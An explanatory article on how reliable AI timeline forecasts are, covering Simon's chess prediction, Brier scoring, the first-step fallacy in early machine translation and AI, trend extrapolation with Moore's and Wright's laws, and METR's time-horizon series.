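# How reliable forecasts drawn from single AI breakthroughs are, and why expert dates often miss

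## What a timeline prediction claims and how it can be scored

A timeline prediction is a statement of when a named capability or event will arrive. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made such predictions since the field began, often soon after a program did something no program had done before. Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award in computing and the Nobel prize in economics, made one of the earliest in a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. He wrote the speech with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

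Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints four predictions Simon made for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

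The chess prediction came true after forty years, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games.

### Capability, approach and consequence

In his sentence about chess, Simon claimed only that a capability would exist by a certain date. People often add two further claims to a prediction like this. One is that the capability will come from a particular approach, meaning a family of methods such as hand-written rules or neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights). The other is that the capability will be widely used or lead to something larger. A prediction can be right about one of these three claims and wrong about the others.

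Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw built their 1950s chess program to play as people do, by pursuing goals, responding to cues on the board and looking at few moves. Simon told the magazine *Omni* that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities at once (Stewart, *Herbert A. Simon*, 1994). Deep Blue, by contrast, could examine 200 million positions a second.

How far that speed explains the victory is disputed, even within a single article. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed the win to brute calculation. In the other half of the article, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that speed had helped only a little. Deep Blue was twice as fast as in its first match with Kasparov a year earlier, but because it had four or five continuations to follow at each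 turn, this added only about half a turn of look-ahead. They credited most of the improvement to better chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better valuations of positions and an ability to distinguish between kinds of position. Yet they also described the machine's basic strategy as "not meant to imitate a human". So even by Simon's account, the program that won was of a different kind from the one behind his prediction.

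The first AI researchers expected great chess play to reveal the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field cited by Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the sources of many early AI forecasts. In his address, Simon also expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds, but he gave no date. Machines still could not do this when a computer beat the chess champion. Simon and Munakata wrote in 1997 that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday environments.

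The same confusion affects current predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. It distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

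### Why one result gives a level but no rate

A breakthrough is a single result, new to its field, that observers treat as a large advance. Simon could point to several in 1957. The Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Newell and Shaw, proved theorems in formal logic. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play basic chess. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

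Each of these results showed what a machine could do at one moment. Predicting a date also requires a rate of progress, which takes at least two measurements of the same thing at different times. Suppose a program scores 40 out of 100 on a fixed test this year. If last year's best program scored 35, the field is gaining 5 points a year and would need another twelve years to reach 100. If last year's best scored 10, the field is gaining 30 points a year and would need two.

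A trend is a series of comparable measurements over time, from which a rate of change can be estimated. Extrapolation extends that rate beyond the data, on the assumption that whatever drove the earlier gains (money, people, faster hardware, new ideas) will keep driving them about as strongly. In his address, Simon appealed to the speed of research in the field, but his examples came from unrelated tasks with no common scale, so that speed couldn't be estimated from them. Hans Berliner, a computer-chess researcher who knew the game well, laughed at the prediction. In his recollections, which appear in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he says the chess program had never played a tournament game.

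Simon later said he had misjudged the rate of progress. He told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four" because he had expected the excitement of the field to bring a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. The arithmetic is fair, since progress at a quarter of the expected rate takes four times as long. It is harder to know whether more work in the 1960s would have been enough, because the computers of 1997 were so much faster.

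### Dates and probabilities

"Within ten years" gives a single date. It can be right or wrong, but it leaves out how confident the forecaster is and whether missing by two years would be as surprising as missing by thirty.

A forecaster can express a timeline prediction as a probability distribution over dates. For example, they might give an event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median date is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, here 2040. The range from 2030 to 2075 is an 80% interval because the forecaster puts 80% of the probability inside it. A distribution can also leave some probability for the event never happening.

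News reports tend to give only the median, which leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. A second forecaster might also have a median of 2040 but an 80% interval of 2036 to 2044. If the event came in 2055, the second forecaster would have far more to explain than the first. A median date that passes without the event does not refute a forecast, because the forecaster had put half the probability on later dates.

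A group's median date is the year by which its combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", while a similar survey a year earlier had found 2060. This thirteen-year shift suggests that the median is not precise to the year.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters can break a distribution over dates into yes-or-no questions, such as "will this happen by the end of 2030?", and score the forecast for each one when its date comes. Two scoring measures are common.

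Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

The Brier score measures the size of the errors. For each question, take the stated probability (as a number from 0 to 1), subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

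Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A score of zero is perfect, and lower is better. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of the same ten AI results, and six of them happen. Forecaster A gives every result a 90% chance, while Forecaster B gives five of them 80% and the other five 40%.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Events | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
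| A | 90% | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30 |
| B | 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| B | 40% | 5 | 2 | 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 1.20 |

A's score is 3.30 ÷ 10 = 0.33 and B's is 2.00 ÷ 10 = 0.20. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than A's score. A was overconfident because events rated at 90% happened 60% of the time. B was calibrated at both levels.

Calibration alone does not show much skill, though. Someone who knew only that six in ten such events happen could say 60% every time, be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24. B scores better because B could tell the likelier events from the less likely ones.

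The Brier score is also a "proper" scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 90% has a worse expected score of 0.33.

### What makes a prediction scorable

Most long-range predictions are never scored. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy of forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, found that many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast said automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a machine that plays strong chess and does nothing else would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to check. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, and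 few had reason to expect that anyone would check their accuracy. There was seldom a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend, to show whether a forecast had been hard to get right.

Simon's predictions illustrate this. In 1994 he maintained that all but the chess prediction had come true within the ten years, allowing for a quibble about the word "most" in the one on psychology. Four years later, in the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

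Simon gave no probabilities, but if he had meant 90% for each prediction, his own count of three right and one wrong would give him a Brier score of 0.21, which is respectable. A strict judge who allowed none of the four would give him 0.81. The whole difference comes from the wording. Simon's test for the music prediction was that several professional musicians had found pieces composed by a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting. But he had told his audience in 1957 that a competent judge already thought this of the same university's computer music. By that standard, the prediction had more or less come true before he made it.

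Even the chess prediction can be disputed. Simon had said a computer would be the world's champion, and beating the champion in one six-game match is not quite the same as holding the title.

### HLMI and AGI

Terms for general machine intelligence cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. In its surveys of researchers, the group AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey used the same label for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard.

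"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Other definitions require a machine to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. One group of researchers scores systems across ten areas of human cognition, and put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. Two people can therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether a prediction has come true. The wording of a survey question can also shift the predicted date by decades.

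Forecasting websites make predictions scorable by writing down exactly what would settle a question. Sarma and colleagues note that a target narrow enough to check is usually easier to reach than the broad idea behind it, so dates from these sites probably tend to be earlier than dates from surveys. On Metaculus, one of the largest, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

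No one has a track record of predicting AGI, because it is a single event that has not been shown to have happened. A forecaster's good record on other questions may or may not carry over to AGI.

### Three kinds of expert

"Experts predict" can refer to people with quite different knowledge.

- **Researchers in the field** know the methods and their weak points. Few have practice in putting probabilities on dates, or have ever had their forecasts scored.
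- **Trained forecasters** have that practice. The best of them, known as superforecasters, earned the name in scored tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. In the best-known of these tournaments most questions ran for only one to six months, which says little about skill over decades.
- **Company leaders** can see unreleased systems and know what their firms plan to spend. Some of them put AGI one to four years away as of early 2026. They also have a stake in the answer, because optimistic forecasts attract money and staff.

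There is no established way to weigh the first two against each other. In one tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

A prediction may also have a purpose other than accuracy. Berliner recalled Simon defending the chess prediction by saying that such statements motivate a field to pursue important goals. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, a reply in the journal that had published the address, advised anyone hoping to be honoured as a prophet never to "make negative predictions."

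People who have studied past predictions disagree about how to treat the next one. Some hold that an early success shows little about what follows, because progress from there to the final goal may not be continuous. Others would set single results aside and extend long series of measurements, because steady trends have often continued. More sceptical observers think no one's dates deserve much trust, even an expert's. And some point to the recent forecasts that can now be scored, most of which gave dates that were too late.

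## The view that an early success shows little about what follows

In October 1967 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel spoke to the American Society for Cybernetics about what he called the fallacy of the first step. When a computer does something, even badly, that people had thought it could not do, many of them assume that with more development it will soon do it well. Bar-Hillel thought it was usually much easier to get from nothing to a poor performance than from a poor performance to a good one. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) gives his example that a chess program may play its first six or seven moves well and the rest of the game badly.

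The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the same criticism to the whole field. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1965) wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) listed the first-step fallacy first among four mistakes that make predictions about AI overconfident. Her examples include Deep Blue and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people had hailed as first steps towards something much more general.

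### Three assumptions behind a first step

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Mitchell accept that the early successes were real. They object to an inference that rests on three assumptions, which people seldom state:

1. The result and the goal lie on one continuum, so that getting better at the first means getting nearer to the second.
2. The remaining steps are of the same kind as the steps already taken, so the method that produced the result will go on working.
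3. No unseen obstacle lies between the result and the goal.

Each assumption needs its own evidence, and the result provides very little. To support the first, a researcher could show that systems which improve at the narrow task also improve at broader ones. Mitchell thinks people often skip this check because of the words they use. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. Once people describe it as "reading", they easily credit it with everything else human readers do. The names of tests can have the same effect. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several tests of "reading comprehension", but Mitchell points out that a program can do well on many such tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

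Testing the second assumption requires trying the same method on larger and larger problems. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, are the best-known modern evidence of this kind.

The third is the hardest to support. Feigenbaum and Feldman argued that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. They were right, but the evidence would also have been missing if a hurdle existed and no one had yet reached it.

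Doubts about the assumptions also add up. Someone who gives each of the three assumptions an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give only a 51% chance that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### The Georgetown demonstration

The case Bar-Hillel knew best was machine translation. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of journalists. The operator knew no Russian. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, IBM had developed the system with the linguists Leon Dostert and Paul Garvin of Georgetown University, and the story made the front pages the next day.

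The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Dictionary entries carried numerical codes that controlled what the program did. For example, Russian reverses the words in "major general". The second Russian word carried the code 110, which made the program look back for a word with the code 21. If it found one, it printed the two translations in reverse order. The program used word endings to settle some ambiguities. The stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*.

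The Georgetown-IBM translation system worked on sentences that the team had prepared in advance, many of them very similar. Hutchins lists 65, and 51 of them use one of five verbs: prepare, obtain, produce, determine and construct. A typical sentence is "TNT is prepared out of coal".

Dostert admitted that the machine could not yet translate a book, but he forecast that in "five, perhaps three" years, electronic translation might well be a reality in important fields and for several languages. He estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. This estimate puts numbers on the second assumption. The vocabulary would grow eighty-fold and the rules only about seventeen-fold, and nothing of a new kind would be needed.

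Machine translation then gained money and researchers. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the field had the equivalent of three full-time researchers worldwide in 1952, with about $10,000 to spend, and between 200 and 250 by 1958, with about $3 million. Translation got the increase in effort that Simon said computer chess had lacked, yet the system Dostert had forecast still did not appear within his five years.

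Bar-Hillel's explanation was that researchers had quickly solved many problems, which made a working system seem "just around the corner", but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. If people solve the easiest problems first, their early rate of progress will be a poor guide to the later rate, even when they measure it correctly.

Bar-Hillel (1959) had already given an example of a hard problem, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader takes "pen" to mean a child's playpen because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Grammar and word endings don't settle the meaning, so the translator has to know roughly how big things are, and none of the six rules dealt with that. This was the unseen obstacle of the third assumption, and no one could have found it by watching the demonstration. Oettinger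 (1963), a translation researcher who built an early mechanical dictionary, agreed with the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, reviewed the results of machine translation research. It saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future and judged that early translations of simple or selected texts had been misleadingly encouraging. American funding for the research then fell sharply.

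Dostert's date was wrong. But Bar-Hillel had gone further than ALPAC and claimed to have nearly proved that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. It is debatable whether the output always matches an experienced translator's work, which was Bar-Hillel's standard, but machines got much closer to it than he thought possible, mostly by learning from very large collections of text instead of following rules written by linguists.

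### SHRDLU and other small worlds

Researchers can also make early progress by shrinking the problem. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program called SHRDLU that held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks on it. If a user asked it to pick up a big red block, the program worked out the grammar of the request, searched its list of objects for a block that fitted the description, and moved anything on top of that block before lifting it. It also kept a record of its goals, so it could answer questions about why it had moved something.

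Winograd's program had a complete list of everything in its world, with the position of each object, so a problem like Bar-Hillel's pen could hardly arise. To an onlooker, the program still seemed close to understanding. Forbes credits Winograd with moving the field forward by "reducing ambitions", which meant making up a closed world for the computer to talk about.

In 1965, Dreyfus objected to an earlier case, a program that could answer questions about baseball if the user kept to a very restricted vocabulary and grammar. Its admirers called it an "important initial step" towards explaining how people understand language.

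Researchers hoped to enlarge these small worlds until they covered ordinary life, but the methods did not work at that scale. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter in an ordinary conversation. The number of possibilities to search also grows exponentially. Looking four turns ahead in a game with about 7 legal moves per turn, such as checkers, involves 2,401 sequences, compared with 810,000 in a game with about 30, such as chess. A program that searches a small world quickly can therefore be too slow to be useful in a slightly larger one, even if it contains no mistakes.

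The same thing happened commercially in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by specialists in a field. Mitchell describes them as brittle, meaning they often failed in new situations. The specialists relied on common sense without realizing it, so they left it out of the rules.

Winograd came to a rather similar view of the field as a whole. In 1977, in a passage that Mitchell quotes, he compared AI to medieval alchemy. Dreyfus had made the same comparison in a title twelve years earlier, but Winograd's was kinder. He said the alchemists lacked a satisfactory theory, but their experiments provided the data from which chemistry later grew. A first step can be useful in this way even if it does not lead to the goal people had in mind.

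### Dreyfus's boundary and Papert's reply

Dreyfus argued that the optimists lacked evidence. He also asked whether progress in AI was continuous, with each gain taking more effort than the last, as when an object approaches the speed of light, or whether it faced a break, like the one between reaching a treetop and reaching the moon. He believed it faced a break, and he gave two kinds of evidence.

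Across the field, early success had repeatedly led to optimism and then to disappointment. For example, Herbert Gelernter had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he claimed that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by 1963.

Dreyfus also drew evidence from how people think. Simon and Newell had recorded a chess player who first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through the possible moves. Programs could work through moves, but Dreyfus argued that noticing the rook was a different process, which draws on a vague awareness of the whole board and which step-by-step programs could not reproduce. He thought everyday language depended on similar abilities. He wrote that significant progress in either area would have to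 wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the boundary of what digital computers could do "is near".

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that machines have some limit in principle, that the field was stagnating, and that the limit was close. The first claim is of little use unless someone can say where the limit is. Papert answered the second by arguing that outsiders mistake maturity for stagnation. The pioneers of flight built whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on metals or control and might never build one.

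His main objection to the third was that Dreyfus never dealt in quantities. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, yes or no, when the useful questions were how well they played and on what size of machine. If a task defeats the computers of the 1950s, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity may still manage it. Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier:

- things that no finite machine can do;
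- gaps in current theory;
- shortage of money and computing power;
- shortage of talented people.

He thought Dreyfus had taken the last two for the first.

Some of Dreyfus's examples were already out of date when Papert wrote. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time. Dreyfus had also cited print-reading machines as something repeatedly promised but not delivered, yet by 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale. And he had drawn pessimistic conclusions from a robot arm that took minutes to pick up a block. Papert replied that the experimenters had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that they had since cut the time by a factor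 of ten. Dreyfus made much the same mistake here as the optimists, inferring a limit from performance at one moment where they had inferred a rate of progress.

Bar-Hillel heard Papert praise Greenblatt's program the day before his 1967 talk, and told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong about chess. He later also played the program himself. It made its opening moves quickly and "by the book", but at the tenth move he tried something that experts would not recommend. The program took about a minute and a half to reply and blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. His example had therefore fairly described the best chess program of 1967, even though the same program could beat Dreyfus.

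But this did not mean the weakness would last. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion thirty years later, which disproved Dreyfus's claim about chess. A reviewer of Dreyfus's work wrote in The New York Review of Books that the field's old boasts and disappointments were becoming less relevant to its prospects, since its methods had changed. That change supports Dreyfus in one respect, because much of the later progress in language came from approaches very unlike the ones he attacked, though they still ran on the kind of computer he had ruled out.

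### First steps that did lead on

If the first-step argument counted against every early success, it would also count against those that led to further progress. Papert complained that a critic can always ask for one more thing. If a program plays chess well, the critic objects that it was programmed and did not learn, and if it does learn, that the conditions were artificial.

Dostert had called his demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. Papert made the same comparison for Greenblatt's chess program. The first flight lasted twelve seconds, and anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have been wrong. In AI, the image-recognition network AlexNet won a contest in 2012, and years of progress with the same family of methods followed.

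Spectators could not have told the two kinds of first step apart by how impressive they were. Dostert's machine probably impressed people more than the Wrights' twelve-second flight. The difference was in the method. According to Papert, one of the Wrights' great contributions was to give up on an aircraft that was stable by itself and build one unstable enough for the pilot to control. Later designers could build on this, though the public could not see it. Dostert's team had six rules and a set of sentences that suited them, and there was no evidence that the rules would work on sentences chosen by someone else.

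The argument therefore shows that an early success does not guarantee reaching the goal, and that people who give a date based on one need some evidence for each of the three assumptions. It does not show that the goal is far off. To show that, a critic would have to identify an obstacle and give some reason to think that removing it will take a long time. Dreyfus's tree-climber is persuasive because everyone knows how far away the moon is, but nobody in 1965 knew how far away machine intelligence was. Bar-Hillel identified a real obstacle in translation and was right that it would defeat the systems of his day, but he had no good way of knowing how long it would last.

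### The argument against current dates

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, two academics at the University of Washington, define the first-step fallacy as the idea that surprising recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson for students from around the start of 2025, they use this argument against a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

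An argument from several years of progress is harder to rebut than the one Bar-Hillel criticized, because it draws on how fast systems have improved as well as what they can do. A critic therefore needs some reason to expect progress to slow. Bergstrom and West gave several reasons, and they expected language models to improve somewhat and then run into fundamental limits.

One prediction was that progress would slow as human writing ran out, because models trained on the output of earlier models get worse as rare cases disappear from the data with each round. In one demonstration, a model that drew handwritten digits was producing blurred, nearly identical shapes after 30 rounds. No general slowdown has appeared so far. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September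 2024. Developers seem to have found ways round the problem for now, but it may remain.

Bergstrom and West also mocked the reasoning that language models cannot do mathematics yet but will only get better. That reasoning proved right about mathematics. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

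Skeptics' doubts about AI-written scientific papers have held up better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Another limit was handling unfamiliar situations, such as an overturned lorry in front of a self-driving car. Scores on tests of this ability have risen quickly, at least in simulation. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions, the best score rose from 0.5% around its launch in March 2026 to 62.7% in September under the organisers' standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But these environments are far simpler than a road.

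Bergstrom and West also expected that people would have to stay involved in the work. This was still true of long tasks in September 2026. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Amodei's deadline, the end of 2027, has not yet passed.

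## The view that long measured series should be extended

Bar-Hillel objected to reasoning from one result. Forecasters who extrapolate trends can accept his objection, because they start from a series of comparable measurements. They assume that advances will keep arriving at about the same rate, so they don't need to know what the next one will be. They can also check how well this assumption would have worked in the past.

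### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, which is growth of about 40% a year. Researchers have since found steady percentage improvement in many products that have nothing to do with computers, although it is usually much slower. They now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

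cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−gt)

Here g is the rate of improvement. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, the cost follows a straight line.

Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright published a paper on the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. He attributed falling labour costs to workers' growing experience and better tools, and he looked only at the manufacture of a fixed design, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). In its general form, the law relates cost to the total number of units produced so far:

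cost = constant × (total units produced)^(−w)

Each doubling of total production therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, the cut is 20%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production of almost every technology had grown exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by a fixed percentage each year, so the two laws give the same curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

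Under Moore's law, doubling investment doesn't change the date, whereas under Wright's law, progress speeds up if people make more units sooner. Simon made an argument like Wright's when he blamed his missed chess date on how little work people had put into computer chess.

### Testing the method on the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law by hindcasting. They picked a past date, made a forecast using only earlier data, and compared it with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances and food, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in total.

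Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels, 39% for transistors and 57% for DNA sequencing. The faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress tended to be. But once Farmer and Lafond adjusted for how erratic each technology had been, the forecast errors followed roughly the same pattern for all of them. Past forecasts for chemicals can therefore help people estimate how wrong a forecast for solar panels is likely to be.

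One forecast, based on 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, was that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Unlike this forecast, few AI timeline predictions have come with a tested error estimate.

Expert opinion has a worse record on energy costs than extrapolation from measured data. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too high. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study in which curves based on Wright's law outperformed expert estimates of energy costs. The geothermal paper adds that new technologies often have too little data for such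 a curve.

In their hindcasting test, however, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. The test would also miss technologies that people abandoned after a few years, because they would not have a long series. It therefore shows that lasting trends were fairly predictable, but it gives less evidence about whether a new trend will last.

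### How the error depends on the number of measurements

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the forecast errors should be. They used the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage change becomes a steady amount added or subtracted each year. In their simplest model, a random walk with drift, the yearly change is a constant (the drift) plus a random shock with mean zero and variance s². The shocks are permanent, so an unusually large fall in cost in one year lowers the starting point for all later years.

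The error of a forecast made t years ahead can be derived in four steps:

1. The forecaster averages m observed yearly changes to estimate the drift. This average includes the average of m shocks, so its variance is s²/m.
2. The forecaster adds t times the estimated drift to today's value. This also multiplies the error in the drift by t, which contributes a variance of t² × s²/m.
3. During the t years of the forecast, t new shocks occur. They contribute a variance of t × s².
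4. The past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

error variance = s²(t + t²/m)

The square root of this is the standard error. For a forecast five years ahead, it falls as the number of observed changes rises:

| Yearly changes observed (m) | t + t²/m | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5.5s |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2s |
| 20 | 6.25 | 2.5s |
| No limit | 5 | 2.2s |

For solar panels, s is about 0.15. With a drift of −0.10 a year, the expected price after five years is 61% of today's. A forecaster with 33 yearly changes would get a range of 42% to 87%, taking one standard error on each side. With a single change, even one equal to the true drift, the range would be 27% to 138%, so the forecaster could not be confident that the price would fall.

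In practice, a forecaster with only one yearly change could not estimate s. To estimate s², a forecaster adds up the squared differences between each yearly change and the average change, then divides by m − 1. With one change, both the sum and m − 1 are zero, so the estimate is undefined.

Comparing a breakthrough with the best result before it gives only one change. A forecaster can use that change to estimate the rate of progress but can't tell how wrong the estimate might be, so one breakthrough doesn't give a usable trend. The forecaster can borrow a value of s from other technologies, but then has to assume that the new one resembles them.

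A few more changes help only gradually, because the estimate of s is still poor. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated s², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes. This factor is 2 for five changes and about 1.1 for twenty. With three changes or fewer, the expected squared error has no finite value.

The real squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added this tendency to the model, its predictions closely matched the real errors.

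### METR's time horizons and the choice of window

The best-known series for AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates how long the tasks would take them. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks several times. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the success rate on this curve is 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually works much faster.

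METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. It also gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend started. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 31 times that horizon, so the horizon would have to double about five times to reach it.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
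|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Mid-2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 |

The dates are about a year and a half apart, although they come from the same organisation and overlapping data. If the true rate has been constant, a forecaster should use the longest window, because it has the most measurements. If the rate changed in 2024, the older measurements are misleading. It is hard to tell from the data which is the case. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's trend is clear over several years but hard to distinguish from noise over shorter periods. For example, the error ranges of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously more capable.

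The starting point of the extrapolation is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about one doubling either way. With a doubling time of 131 days, this uncertainty shifts the forecast date by four or five months in each direction.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and removed some flawed ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and the estimate for GPT-5 went up by 55%. Farmer and Lafond had a similar difficulty with televisions, which improved so much that the price of "one television" referred to different things in different decades.

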